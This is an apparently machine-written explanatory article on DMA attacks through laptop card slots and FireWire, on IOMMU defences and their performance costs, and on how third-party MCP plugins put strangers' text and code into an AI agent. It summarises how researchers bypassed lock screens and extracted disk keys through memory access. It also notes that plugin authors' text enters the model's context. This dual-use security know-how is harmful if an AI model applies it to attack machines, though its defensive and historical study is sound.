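# DMA attacks through expansion cards, the IOMMU, and the containment of third-party plugins in AI agents

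## Expansion cards, direct memory access and AI tool plugins

Direct memory access (DMA) is the transfer of data between a device and a computer's main memory without the processor copying it. Disk controllers, graphics cards and network cards depend on it. In a DMA attack, a malicious device uses this access to read memory it should not be able to read, such as passwords or encryption keys, or to overwrite part of the operating system. Many laptops of the late 1990s and 2000s had a side slot that accepted devices capable of DMA. The main defence is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), hardware that translates and checks the memory addresses a device tries to access.

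A similar arrangement has developed in software since 2024. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and many agents load third-party plugins to gain new abilities. Installing a plugin, like installing an expansion card, puts a stranger's product into a system that holds things worth stealing. People usually do it because the system is less useful without the added product.

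### How a device moves data

Without DMA, the processor does the copying itself. It fetches a small piece of data from the device, stores it in memory and repeats this until the transfer ends, which typically leaves it no time for other work. With DMA, the processor only starts the transfer. The device driver, the part of the operating system that runs a particular device, sets aside a region of memory called a buffer and supplies its address and length. The processor then does other work until it receives a signal that the transfer is over.

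In early personal computers, a separate chip, the DMA controller, carried out these transfers for the devices. Software loaded the address and the byte count into the controller, so the device had no influence over where its data went. The controller in the original IBM PC could also reach only the first megabyte of memory. Bus mastering removed this intermediary by letting a device start its own memory transfers over the bus, the shared connection between the parts of a computer. PCI, the bus Intel introduced in 1992, has no central DMA controller. A PCI device requests control of the bus, waits for it to be granted, and then issues ordinary read and write commands, each with an address the device provides.

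The driver assigns the device a buffer, but on a plain PCI system nothing restricts the device to that buffer.

### Physical and virtual addresses

A physical address identifies a location in the actual memory. Ordinary programs use only virtual addresses, which a part of the processor called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical ones on every access. The MMU uses page tables, which map memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each.

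Suppose a mail program reads virtual address 8,200. Counting pages from zero, that address is 8 bytes into page 2, because 2 × 4,096 + 8 = 8,200. If the mail program's table maps page 2 to physical page 900, the MMU fetches the byte at physical address 900 × 4,096 + 8 = 3,686,408. A game on the same computer can also read virtual address 8,200. Its table maps page 2 to physical page 41, so it gets the byte at physical address 167,944 instead.

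The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes these tables, and the processor switches tables whenever it switches programs. Each entry also includes permissions to read, write or execute. If a program tries to use an address that has no entry, the MMU blocks the access and hands control to the kernel. The game cannot read the mail program's private memory because no address it can use maps to that memory.

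All of this happens inside the processor, but a device's transfers reach memory by another route. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's manual for driver writers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains this with the example of a single buffer. The driver receives a virtual address for the buffer, X, which the MMU maps to the physical address Y. The driver can use X, but the device cannot, because DMA does not go through the processor's virtual memory system. On some simple machines, the device uses Y directly. On many others, it uses a third address, Z, which an IOMMU translates to Y.

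On the simple machine, a device that can request Y can just as easily request an address a million bytes further on. The page tables that separate the game from the mail do not restrict the device. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks through PCI Express, the successor to PCI, states that a malicious or compromised device can potentially reach all of physical memory, even if the system's designers intended only certain regions for DMA. The main natural limit is the length of the addresses a device can produce. With 32-bit addresses, a device can reach 4 GiB, far more memory than a 1990s laptop had.

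### CardBus, ExpressCard and ordinary USB

Laptops have no room for desktop expansion cards, so in 1990 an industry association, PCMCIA, published a standard for removable cards about the size of a credit card. The early cards were 16-bit and were used at first mainly for extra memory. CardBus, which followed in 1995 and appeared in laptops from late 1997, carried the 32-bit PCI bus and added bus mastering. Electrically, a CardBus network card was more or less a desktop PCI card in a smaller case, but its owner could insert it while the computer was running.

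ExpressCard, the successor to CardBus, dates from 2003 and was common on high-end laptops from the mid-2000s to the early 2010s. Its slot carries both PCI Express and USB, and a card's maker chooses which to use. Two ExpressCards could look alike and fit the same slot but have very different access to the computer.

*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019), a study of malicious devices and the IOMMU, distinguishes devices that share memory with the computer from devices that only pass messages. A PCI Express card shares memory, issuing its own reads and writes. An ordinary USB device exchanges messages with a host controller, a component inside the computer that performs the DMA using buffers the driver chose. A malicious USB stick would first have to exploit a flaw in the host controller to attack memory directly. Markettos and colleagues thought this might be feasible but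 did not explore it.

A device that can only pass messages can still do harm. A USB stick that presents itself as a keyboard can type commands, and the computer will act on them, but the stick cannot pick an address in memory and read it.

Users cannot reliably tell from the outside whether a port gives devices DMA. FireWire, an early competitor to USB, gave external devices DMA, which USB did not. A modern USB-C socket may carry plain USB or Thunderbolt, Intel's external connection for PCI Express devices, and the plug is the same shape for both. Markettos and colleagues observe that people who borrow a charger or a docking station may not understand how much access they are granting.

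### Trusted computing base and confused deputy

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. For the protection that stops one user of a computer from reading another user's files, it includes the processor and the kernel. A calculator program is not part of it, because the kernel confines the program however badly it behaves. A network card with unrestricted DMA is part of it, because the card can rewrite the kernel's data. The card is "trusted" in the sense that the files are safe only if it behaves correctly, even though the owner may know nothing about its maker. An IOMMU is meant to remove the card from the trusted computing base while leaving it installed.

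A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority on an attacker's behalf. For example, a compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable software, might have permission to write to a shared computer's billing file so that it can charge for its use. A user without access to that file tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The kernel allows the write because it checks the compiler's permissions, not the user's. Stronger isolation between programs would not have prevented this, because the user never bypassed it.

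### Agents, runtimes and plugins

A language model on its own only produces text. As Granados (2026) describes, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. The model has to guess at anything the user has not reported back.

The agent runtime takes over the user's part in this. It is the ordinary program that runs the loop, calls the tools and feeds results to the model. The text the model receives at each step is its context, which includes the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. While it runs, the model can learn about the task only through this context. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-in-SoS*, a survey of weaknesses in plugin code, that programmers of conventional software typically fix in advance which component calls which,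 whereas in an agent the model's output determines the order of calls and their arguments while the program is running.

A plugin is third-party code or instructions that an agent can load to gain a new ability. Many plugins are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools hosted by a separate server program. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. Developers adopted MCP quickly, and by July 2026 its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

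An MCP server may run on a remote machine or on the user's own, and a local one starts with the privileges of the process that hosts it. A skill, another kind of plugin, is a package of written instructions for an agent and may include its own programs. A skill for preparing accounts might contain two pages on the firm's preferred layout and a short script that adds up columns. The instructions enter the context as text, and the model can then request that the runtime execute the script.

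The introduction for newcomers from Model Context Protocol (2026) compares MCP to a USB-C port, meaning that one standard connector replaces many. The comparison also fits in a way that was probably unintended, because users cannot tell from the connector alone how much the connected device or plugin can access.

### The path of one tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, uses a weather lookup as its example. Before the model can use any tools, the runtime's client, the component that implements the protocol, requests a list of them from the server. The server returns an entry with a name ("get_weather"), a one-line description in English, and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. This schema has one required input, a location given as a city name or zip code. The runtime puts the entry into the model's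 context, which now contains text written by whoever wrote the server.

When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces structured text that names the tool and gives "New York" as the location. This text is only a request, and nothing has happened outside the model yet. The runtime reads the request and can run the call, refuse it, or show it to the user first. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the interface design to each application.

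If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server the tool's name and the argument. The server runs its own code, which neither the model nor the client can observe through the protocol, and returns a result, in this case 72°F and partly cloudy, with a flag showing that no error occurred. The runtime adds this text to the context and runs the model again. The model may then answer the user or request another tool. Under the specification, clients should also pass error text to the model. If a travel tool rejects a past date, for example, the model can then correct the date and retry.

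The server's author therefore supplies text to the model in both the tool's description and its result. The list of tools can change, and a server can notify clients when it does. Tools may also carry annotations about their behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification leaves the choice of trusted servers to the client.

In longer tasks, the model must also carry identifiers between calls. MCP keeps no session between requests, so a shopping server that needs to remember a basket returns an identifier for it, and the model copies that identifier into each later call. Model Context Protocol advises treating such an identifier as a name that confers no permission. It says a server that knows who its callers are should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. A server that skipped the check could end up like the compiler in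 the billing example, using its own access to open one customer's basket for another.

### Strangers by default

Card slots and MCP were built on different assumptions about what would connect to them. Markettos and colleagues write that the thousands of device drivers in an operating system developed around "historic mutual trust" between the computer and its hardware. By contrast, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP's Open-World Vision* (2026), Nate Barbettini describes MCP's aim as letting clients and servers work together without any prior connection, so that a user can paste in a web address and the agent gains new capabilities. Signing in or giving consent may still be necessary.

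The host, meaning the computer or agent runtime that admits an add-on, has to decide what to do with an add-on that it needs but cannot trust. It could refuse the add-on and lose what it provides, such as a network connection or weather data. It could also admit the add-on without protection against it, which is roughly what laptops with a CardBus slot did for years.

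## Card slots without memory protection, 1990s to 2012

PCI expansion cards were originally internal parts. Anyone who could open the case to fit one could also have taken the disk, so checking every memory transfer a card made would have protected little. Devine and Vissian (2009), in *Compromission physique par le bus PCI*, give performance as the original reason PCs with x86 (Intel-compatible) processors let devices use memory unchecked.

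CardBus extended the PCI bus to a slot on the outside of the laptop. Inserting a card took a second and no tools, and the computer still did not check the card's memory transfers. FireWire gave devices much the same access through a cable. *Hit by a Bus* (Boileau, 2006) groups FireWire with PCI and CardBus rather than with USB, although people used it like USB, to connect music players and external disks.

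### Debugging and forensics

Some early uses of this access were benign. According to *Memory Forensics over the IEEE 1394 Interface* (Witherden, 2010), system developers had long used FireWire to inspect a running kernel while debugging it. Few people outside the Apple world paid attention, because few other computers had the port before 2002. In 2003 a programmer known as Quinn "The Eskimo!" won a Mac programming prize for a screensaver that worked on another computer over FireWire.

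Forensic investigators wanted the same access to collect evidence that may exist only in memory after a break-in. The Code Red and SQL Slammer worms, for example, never wrote themselves to disk. A program that copies memory relies on the kernel, which the intruder may have altered, and loading the program overwrites some of the evidence. *A hardware-based memory acquisition procedure for digital investigations* (Carrier and Grand, 2004) proposed using a PCI card instead. The finished card would stay off the bus until someone pressed a switch on the back of the computer. It would then pause the processor and copy all of memory to external storage.

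Carrier and Grand's prototype, Tribble, had neither the switch nor the storage, but it could read the memory of a desktop PC running Windows 2000. Its output included a sentence they had typed into Notepad. The computer froze when the card read one area reserved for video memory and firmware, so they skipped it. The card had to be in the machine before the incident, which made it practical mainly for important servers. They left CardBus for later work.

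They chose DMA because an intruder who controlled the operating system would find it very hard to interfere with. This also helps an attacker who uses DMA, because the operating system's defences cannot interfere with it either.

### FireWire attacks, 2004 to 2009

Maximillian Dornseif, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, presented "0wned by an iPod" at the PacSec conference in Tokyo in November 2004. His advisory *FireWire Security issues* (2004) says a connected device could capture or alter the screen, crash the computer, raise a program's privileges and disable password prompts. The tested versions of FreeBSD, Mac OS X and Knoppix, a form of Linux, all allowed the memory access and had no obvious setting to turn it off. Windows 2000 crashed whenever the researchers connected a Mac, so the tests did not establish whether Windows was exposed.

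The standard for FireWire controllers already included filters that could refuse these memory requests, but most operating systems did not use them or gave users no way to set them. Dornseif recommended that systems refuse all such access by default, and asked the FreeBSD developers whether there was any reason not to. The main reason to allow it was speed. Witherden explains that direct access reduces the processor's work when a FireWire disk transfers large blocks of data, but that devices do not strictly need it.

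Boileau, a security consultant, demonstrated the attack on a laptop running Windows XP at the Ruxcon conference in 2006. Windows gave direct memory access only to devices that identified themselves as a type that should have it, but it could not verify the identification. The access was intended (Boileau called it "a feature, not a bug"), so there was no programming mistake to patch.

The talk attracted little notice for more than a year. *Unlocking Windows Using FireWire* (Jarno, 2008), a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, remarks that the problem had been public since 2004 without gaining wide attention. *Firewire in the limelight* (Frantzen, 2008) links the growing interest in 2008 to that year's "cold boot" research, which showed that memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power. Boileau also released his unlocking program in early 2008. *Firewire Attack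 on Windows Vista* (Mueller, 2008) announced that Mueller's colleagues at the consultancy SEC Consult had made the same attack work on Vista, a newer version of Windows, and in 2009 the Security Research Lab reported that Windows 7 was also susceptible.

It remained unclear who was responsible for fixing this. A Microsoft spokesman, quoted in a 2008 post to the cryptography mailing list, said the claims were "not software vulnerabilities" but reflected an industry-wide issue of hardware design. The attack had worked on Mac OS X and Linux before anyone showed it on Windows, which supports his view. But software controlled the filters Dornseif described, so operating system vendors could have done more.

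### CardBus attacks, 2006 to 2009

The public record for CardBus is thinner. David Hulton spoke on CardBus bus mastering at the ShmooCon conference in early 2006. ShmooCon's *Cardbus Bus-Mastering* (2006), the abstract for the talk, promised an open-source design for a CardBus controller, code for reading and writing a laptop's memory, and demonstrations. Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2006* (2006), an attendee's report, says that Hulton described taking passwords and keys from memory, unlocking screensavers and planting malicious programs, but had no demonstration. He may well have had suitable hardware, because he worked for Pico Computing, which was developing CardBus cards with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reprogram.

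Later researchers could not check what Hulton had presented. SC Media's *Black Hat Wireless Vulnerabilities* notes that no slides or video of the talk had appeared. Boileau wrote that Hulton had "apparently" presented such an attack but that he could not find a link, and Devine and Vissian could not find one three years later either. The talk is evidence that people in the field understood the risk by 2006, but it does not establish that anyone had a working card.

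In June 2009, Devine and Vissian, who worked for the French defence company Thales, presented an attack card at SSTIC, a French security conference. OSSIR's *Compte Rendu SSTIC 2009* (2009), an attendee's summary, gives the card's price as $300. The card changed the contents of memory as soon as they inserted it, and Windows displayed no message. They considered this stealthier than a FireWire attack, in which the operating system's FireWire driver has to handle the new device.

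They described one version that disabled the password check in Windows XP and another that ran their own code inside a privileged Windows process. The code only displayed a message box. During development, mistakes in handling the bus often crashed the test computers, and one laptop froze until they ejected the card.

### Laptops without a FireWire port

In March 2008 a contributor to the Bugtraq security mailing list argued that average users had little to worry about, since most of their notebooks lacked FireWire. Another contributor replied, in a message archived by Openwall (2008), that a PCMCIA slot was enough, because an attacker could insert a FireWire card.

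A FireWire adapter is an ordinary PCI device in a CardBus slot and a PCI Express device in an ExpressCard slot. Nearly all FireWire controllers follow one standard, so they can share a single driver, which is normally already installed. Witherden found that Windows, Mac OS X and Linux all configured a newly inserted adapter automatically, even on a locked machine. The laptop then had a FireWire port with the same access to memory as a built-in one.

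The adapter also made the attack much easier. Devine and Vissian had to design circuits that implemented the PCI protocol directly. With an ordinary FireWire adapter from a shop, an attacker could use the existing FireWire tools on a laptop built without a FireWire port, so the lack of a port was little evidence that a laptop was safe.

### Why locks, permissions and encryption did not help

The code that checks a login password sits in memory while the computer runs, so a device that can write to memory can change that code. A device with access to memory can also bypass file permissions, which the kernel checks when a program tries to open a file. The device can read whatever parts of the file are already in memory without opening it, or alter the kernel's record of which user a program belongs to.

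Disk encryption protects a disk while the computer is switched off. Once the computer is running, the encryption software needs the key and usually keeps it in memory, where passwords remain too. Witherden found between four and ten copies of the user's login password in the memory of Macs, several of which came from FileVault, Apple's disk encryption.

Manufacturers and researchers responded by trying to keep disk keys out of memory. Some disks do their own encryption and hold the key in a part of the drive that the computer cannot read. But the drive decrypts everything for a running system, so an attacker who gets past the lock screen can copy the files. Tresor, a research system for Linux, kept the key only in the processor. *Tresor Hunt* (2012) describes an attack that defeated this protection in seconds, without crashing the computer, by using DMA to write to memory as well as read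 it. According to the paper, the attack applies to every system that keeps disk keys only in the processor, and to any connection with DMA, including ExpressCard.

A laptop that was off when a thief took it could still be at risk. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can get its key from a security chip in the computer without the user typing anything. Tenable's *CIS MS Windows 7 v3.2.0 Level 1 Bitlocker*, a configuration benchmark, notes that this lets the computer start without any prior authentication. The thief can turn the laptop on and wait for the login screen, by which point the key is in memory.

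### What the defences cost

The crudest defence was to physically disable the port. Dornseif suggested filling a laptop's FireWire socket with epoxy, or disconnecting the internal wires on a desktop, and Devine and Vissian suggested resin for card slots. This blocked attacks through that port, but the owner could no longer use it. Sealing only the FireWire socket achieved little on a laptop that also had a card slot, for the reason the Bugtraq contributor gave.

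Disabling drivers was reversible but less thorough. Windows had no setting that stopped a FireWire disk from reading memory while letting it work as a disk, so Witherden advised disabling FireWire entirely before leaving the computer. On Macs, setting a firmware password turned off direct memory access, although Apple did not document this effect. An older Linux driver had an option to turn it off, but its replacement did not, so users of the newer driver had to give up FireWire disks to get the same protection.

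Microsoft's *Blocking the SBP-2 driver and Thunderbolt controllers to reduce 1394 DMA* recommends blocking the Windows driver for FireWire storage. It warns that external FireWire storage will stop working, that some computers enable DMA on these ports before Windows takes control, and that the measure does not protect CardBus or ExpressCard slots. To protect those slots, an owner had to disable them and lose the use of any network card or other device that needed them. Some companies bought software that blocked particular products, such as iPods. Boileau thought this approach would generally fail, which makes sense if a malicious device can supply any description of itself.

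The writer on the cryptography mailing list who quoted Microsoft's spokesman proposed a narrower restriction, under which Windows would by default refuse new FireWire or PCMCIA devices while the screen was locked. The inconvenience would have been small, mainly a wait for anyone who connected a device before logging in. Microsoft eventually offered something similar. Its *Locking up your BitLocker* recommends a Windows 10 setting that blocks DMA from newly connected PCI devices until a user logs in. The setting stops an attack by a stranger at an unattended laptop, but not one from a malicious card that the owner inserts while working.

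Witherden considered main memory "an inherently insecure resource" on any machine an attacker could touch, and recommended turning the computer off when unattended. Sleep mode was no substitute because it keeps memory powered, with the encryption keys still in it. Hibernation was a compromise that writes memory to the disk, which must itself be encrypted, and then cuts the power. Shutting down and hibernating both delayed the user at every break, and Carrier and Grand note that many servers are designed never to turn off. Memory chips also retained data for a short period after shutdown, and shutting down gave little protection to a BitLocker computer that started without a password.

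Many experts fell back on physical custody. Boileau started from the claim that physical access to an ordinary computer is "game over", and he observed that most organisations relied on someone watching the computers. But that person would be looking for screwdrivers and boot disks. By 2006 ordinary PCs were in internet cafés and public kiosks, where a customer plugging in an iPod would not have looked suspicious. Custody also fails when the authorised user connects the malicious device. Dornseif's main precaution against that was to warn employees not to plug unknown FireWire devices into computers that held sensitive information.

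A few proposals would have limited the memory a card could reach. Devine and Vissian suggested that Linux could reserve the first 4 GiB of memory for device buffers and keep its own code and data above that, where a card with 32-bit addresses could not reach. This required more than 4 GiB of memory, which was a lot for a laptop in 2009, and it would not have stopped an ExpressCard, since PCI Express devices can use 64-bit addresses. They also pointed to the IOMMU, which some processors and Linux already supported. Several Linux distributions, including Debian, had left it off for compatibility, and according to Markettos and colleagues, no operating system turned it on by default to protect against malicious devices until 2012.

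## How the IOMMU confines a device, and how it came into use

The IOMMU checks a device's requests against page tables, much as the MMU does for programs. The address in each request is an I/O virtual address. Intel's version is called VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi and Arm's is the System MMU. Markettos and colleagues describe the three as broadly similar.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a network card is waiting for a 1,500-byte packet. The driver has set aside a buffer at the start of physical page 700, at physical address 700 × 4,096 = 2,867,200. The steps below follow the description of Linux on Intel hardware in *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016).

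The driver first requests a mapping by giving the kernel the buffer's address, its size and the kind of access the card needs, in this case writing. The kernel picks an unused I/O virtual page, say page 50, and writes an entry in the card's page table that links page 50 to physical page 700 and allows writing. It then returns the I/O virtual address 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 to the driver. From this point the card owns the buffer, and the kernel should not access it.

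The driver puts the address 204,800 and the buffer's length into a list that the card reads. When the packet arrives, the card sends a write request with that address. On PCI Express, the request also carries a 16-bit number that identifies the sender. The IOMMU uses this number to find the card's table and the address to find the entry in that table. It checks that the entry allows writing, then replaces page 50 with page 700 and keeps the position within the page. The first byte of the packet therefore lands at physical address 2,867,200.

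Looking through the tables takes extra memory accesses, so the IOMMU caches recent translations in the IOTLB (input-output translation lookaside buffer). When the card signals that the packet is complete, the driver asks the kernel to remove the mapping. The kernel deletes the table entry, but the IOTLB may still hold a copy that the IOMMU would keep using. The kernel therefore puts an invalidation command into a queue that the IOMMU reads, and the kernel can wait for confirmation. Once the cached copy is gone, the card can't access the buffer and the kernel can safely read the packet.

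If the card sends a write to 208,896, the first byte of page 51, the IOMMU blocks it and notifies the operating system, because the card's table has no entry for that page. The IOMMU also blocks reads from page 50, because that page's entry allows only writing. The card cannot reach physical address 2,867,200 by requesting it directly, because the IOMMU interprets that number as an I/O virtual address in page 700, for which the card has no entry.

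Systems react to a blocked request in different ways. According to Apple's *Direct memory access protections for Mac computers*, a Mac with an Apple processor stops with a kernel panic, which forces a restart. A working device with a correct driver should never cause this.

### The rest of the page

An IOMMU entry covers a whole page, whatever the size of the buffer. The packet takes up 1,500 of the page's 4,096 bytes, so while the mapping exists the card can also write to the other 2,596. If the buffer straddled a page boundary, the kernel would have to map two pages, which would expose 6,692 bytes outside the packet.

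Those bytes often hold other data, because the kernel's ordinary memory allocator packs several small objects into one page without regard to which of them a driver will later share with a device. The card could overwrite the objects next to an incoming packet's buffer and read those next to an outgoing packet's.

Markuze and colleagues argue against the obvious remedy, which is to give every buffer its own page. Network and storage code outside the drivers also allocates buffers that are later used for DMA, so programmers would have to examine every allocation in the kernel and decide whether a device might use it. A 1,500-byte buffer would also take up nearly three times the memory it needs. Linux does use whole pages for the lists through which a driver and a device exchange commands, but these lists are few and last as long as the driver runs.

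### Shared tables and isolation groups

The IOMMU can use a separate table for each device or one table for all of them. With separate tables, a network card can reach only the buffers its driver mapped. With a shared table, it can also reach memory mapped for any other device, including input that the USB controller has just stored from the keyboard. The rest of the kernel's memory remains protected, except for data on the same page as a buffer. Markettos and colleagues found that macOS used a single table on the Intel Macs they tested. Linux uses separate tables, as do Macs with Apple's own processors, where each DMA-capable component has its own IOMMU.

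Separate tables work only if the IOMMU can tell which device sent each request. On a conventional PCI bus, a request carries an address but nothing that identifies its sender. The bridge that passes the request on to PCI Express supplies the same identity for all the devices behind it, so the IOMMU uses the same table for all of them. Markuze and colleagues therefore assume correct identification only on systems that use PCI Express throughout or have at most one device behind each PCI bridge.

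Devices can also bypass the IOMMU by sending requests to each other. A PCI Express switch may route a request directly from one card to another, and because the request is not going to main memory, it does not pass through the IOMMU. An optional feature, Access Control Services, lets the system prevent this direct routing.

Linux puts devices that it cannot isolate from one another into an IOMMU group, the smallest unit that the IOMMU can reliably confine. To give one device in a group to a virtual machine, an administrator must also take the others away from the host.

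An IOMMU can confine some laptop cards more tightly than others. CardBus is a form of conventional PCI, and its slot controller is a bridge that often shares a PCI bus with other parts, such as a built-in FireWire controller. An IOMMU could keep a malicious CardBus card out of the kernel's memory, but not out of buffers that the system had mapped for other devices on that bus. An ExpressCard that uses PCI Express has its own link and its own identity, so it can have its own table. If the card uses the slot's USB connection instead, the USB controller does the DMA, and the IOMMU applies that controller's table.

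For most CardBus laptops the point is theoretical, because they had no IOMMU. In *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment*, Psistakis (2017) notes that the x86 platform had no IOMMU support when the third edition of *Linux Device Drivers* (2005) appeared. CardBus slots had been on sale for more than seven years by then.

### The cost of removing a mapping

The IOTLB holds a limited number of translations. If a device spreads its transfers over many pages, new translations push out older ones, and the IOMMU must reread those from the tables in main memory whenever they are needed again.

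Invalidation is slower still, and can take around 2,000 processor cycles on an Intel chip from 2011. Markuze and colleagues found that on Linux servers with 40-gigabit network cards, a single processor core spent 0.61 microseconds per received packet on invalidation alone. At full speed, such a link delivers a 1,500-byte packet about every 0.3 microseconds.

Sharing the work among more cores made the slowdown worse, because all the cores send their commands through the same queue and a lock lets only one of them use it at a time. With 16 cores receiving packets, the cores waited about 70 microseconds per packet for the lock, and the server received data at a fifth of the speed it reached without an IOMMU.

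Operating systems therefore postpone invalidating cached translations. In one version of Linux, the kernel deletes the table entry at once but batches the invalidations, carrying them out after 250 have accumulated or 10 milliseconds have passed, whichever comes first. Even the list of pending invalidations needed a lock, which again slowed machines with many cores. A later design gave each core its own list, which removed that bottleneck but left old translations in the cache for longer.

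Until the invalidation happens, the device may still have access to a buffer that the kernel treats as reclaimed. The device could alter a packet after the firewall has approved it, or access whatever the kernel has since stored there. Markuze and colleagues had seen Linux crash when a bug in their own code overwrote a buffer just after its release. Postponement was still the default, understandably, because the strict alternative took away most of a busy server's network speed, and the danger came from a malicious device that most server owners did not expect to have.

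### Copying through fixed buffers

Markuze and colleagues proposed avoiding invalidation altogether. Their version of Linux gives each device a set of "shadow" buffers, which it maps once and leaves mapped. The card writes an incoming packet into a shadow buffer, and when the driver requests unmapping, the kernel copies the packet to the buffer the driver supplied. For an outgoing packet, the kernel copies the data into a shadow buffer before the card starts reading it.

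The card never has access to the original buffer, so the rest of the page holding that buffer is safe. A page of shadow buffers holds only other shadow buffers for the same device with the same access rights. The card can still read or change a shadow buffer after the kernel has finished with it, but it can read only data that the system had already given it, and it can no longer change the kernel's copy.

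Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, less than a fifth of the time for an invalidation, even though DMA exists partly to avoid copying. The table shows the speed of receiving large messages as a share of the speed with no IOMMU. The single-core figures for strict and postponed invalidation follow from the ratios that Markuze and colleagues report.

| Method | Rest of the page exposed | Original buffer exposed after unmapping | Speed, 1 core | Speed, 16 cores |
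|---|---|---|---|---|
| No IOMMU | Yes, with all other memory | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Strict invalidation | Yes | No | about 38% | about 20% |
| Postponed invalidation | Yes | Yes, for a time | about 69% | about 100% |
| Copying | No | No | 76% | about 100% |

In the 16-core test, copying used up to 60% more processor time than running with no IOMMU, while postponed invalidation used up to 20% more. On a single core, copying was also 10% to 20% slower than the other methods when the server sent large messages. The network card accepted blocks of up to 64 KB and split them into packets itself, so the kernel had to copy as much as 64 KB at once. Copying that much took 4.65 microseconds and pushed other useful data out of the processor's cache.

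For still larger transfers, such as those of graphics cards, they proposed copying only the partly filled pages at each end of a buffer and mapping the middle in the usual way, with strict invalidation. The delay matters little because such transfers are infrequent. They did not build this part, and their prototype protected only the network card under test, so the measurements do not show how much performance a computer would lose if all its devices were protected.

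The design also depends on trustworthy drivers and a correctly working IOMMU. It does not block harmful data in transfers the system allows, so a malicious disk can still return an altered file.

### From virtual machines to malicious devices

Hardware that translates addresses for devices is older than the PC. IBM offered it on mainframes around 1979, and Sun later built it into workstations. It was mainly a convenience that made a buffer scattered across memory look contiguous to a device and let a device with 32-bit addresses use memory above 4 GiB.

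On PCs, the IOMMU came into use because of virtualisation. A virtual machine's operating system uses memory addresses that its host has made up, so if its driver passes one to a real device, the device reads or writes the wrong part of memory. The host can translate the addresses for every transfer, but this is slow. With an IOMMU, the host loads the virtual machine's memory layout into the IOMMU's tables once, and the virtual machine can then use the device directly, which is called device passthrough. The tables also prevent the device from accessing the memory of the host or other virtual machines.

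Those tables rarely change while a virtual machine runs, so slow invalidation does little harm. But an operating system defending itself against its own devices has to change the tables for almost every transfer. The IOMMU's designers had a different use in mind, which helps explain why the defence added so much overhead when operating systems adopted it.

Apple adopted the IOMMU first, in macOS 10.8.2 in 2012. Early FireWire and Thunderbolt attacks had mostly targeted Macs. Markettos and colleagues credit the change with blocking a large share of DMA attacks, and they quote one attack author's reaction: "DMA does not work! what to do?"

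Apple reduced the performance overhead partly by protecting less. The macOS versions that Markettos and colleagues tested shared one table between all devices. They also set aside memory for network packets when the computer started and left it mapped for every device. This avoided mapping and unmapping each packet, but it let every device read all the network traffic.

Apple's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement. On Macs with Apple's own processors, a device connected by PCI Express or Thunderbolt can reach only the memory that the system has mapped for it. Intel Macs block all DMA from power-on until software opens particular regions of memory. This closes a gap in the IOMMU's protection during startup, before the operating system has written any tables.

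### Windows since 2018

Windows was slower to use the IOMMU. In a survey of operating systems for their 2019 paper, Markettos and colleagues found that Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 did not use it. Windows 10 Enterprise used it only for an optional feature that keeps secrets in a small, separate virtual machine. The IOMMU kept devices out of that virtual machine, but one shared table gave them access to almost all other memory.

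They had first contacted Microsoft in 2016. In 2018, ten years after its spokesman had called DMA attacks a matter of hardware design, the company accepted that it should defend Windows against them. It introduced Kernel DMA Protection with Windows 10 version 1803, at first only for Thunderbolt devices. A computer that had shipped with an earlier version gained the protection from a Windows upgrade only if its manufacturer also supplied new firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Version 1903 extended the protection to internal PCI Express connections, such as the M.2 slots that hold solid-state disks, according to CIAOPS's *All the Guards–Part 8* (2021).

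The protection depends on the device's driver. According to Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection*, a device whose driver supports remapping (Microsoft's word for IOMMU translation) can start at any time but can reach only the memory assigned to it. If the driver does not support remapping, Windows by default blocks the device until a user logs in or unlocks the screen. The device then works normally, even if the user locks the screen again, until someone unplugs it or restarts the computer. Administrators can instead block such devices permanently or always allow them.

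Like the earlier BitLocker setting, this default does little against a malicious device that the owner plugs in while using the computer. Such a device can identify itself as a product with an old driver, and once Windows starts that driver, the IOMMU does not confine the device to its buffers.

Microsoft's *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers* describes an option that lets driver developers accept remapping only when the device is external. The same model of network card might then be confined when it is in a Thunderbolt dock but not when it is installed inside the computer. Graphics cards, which move a lot of data by DMA, gained support for remapping only with Windows 11.

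Windows cannot protect the computer before it has loaded, so Microsoft relies on the firmware until then. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires manufacturers to place every DMA-capable device behind an IOMMU that is on by default, and to block unauthorised DMA during startup. If someone turns the protection off, the firmware must record this in the computer's security chip at every start.

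By 2026 some organisations required Kernel DMA Protection as standard. The US Defense Department's configuration guide for Windows 11 treats its absence as a medium-severity fault, in the version of 19 May 2026 reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Windows 11 Kernel (Direct Memory Access) DMA Protection must be enabled* (2026). Windows turns the feature on automatically on computers that support it. Microsoft lists the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions as supported, but not Home.

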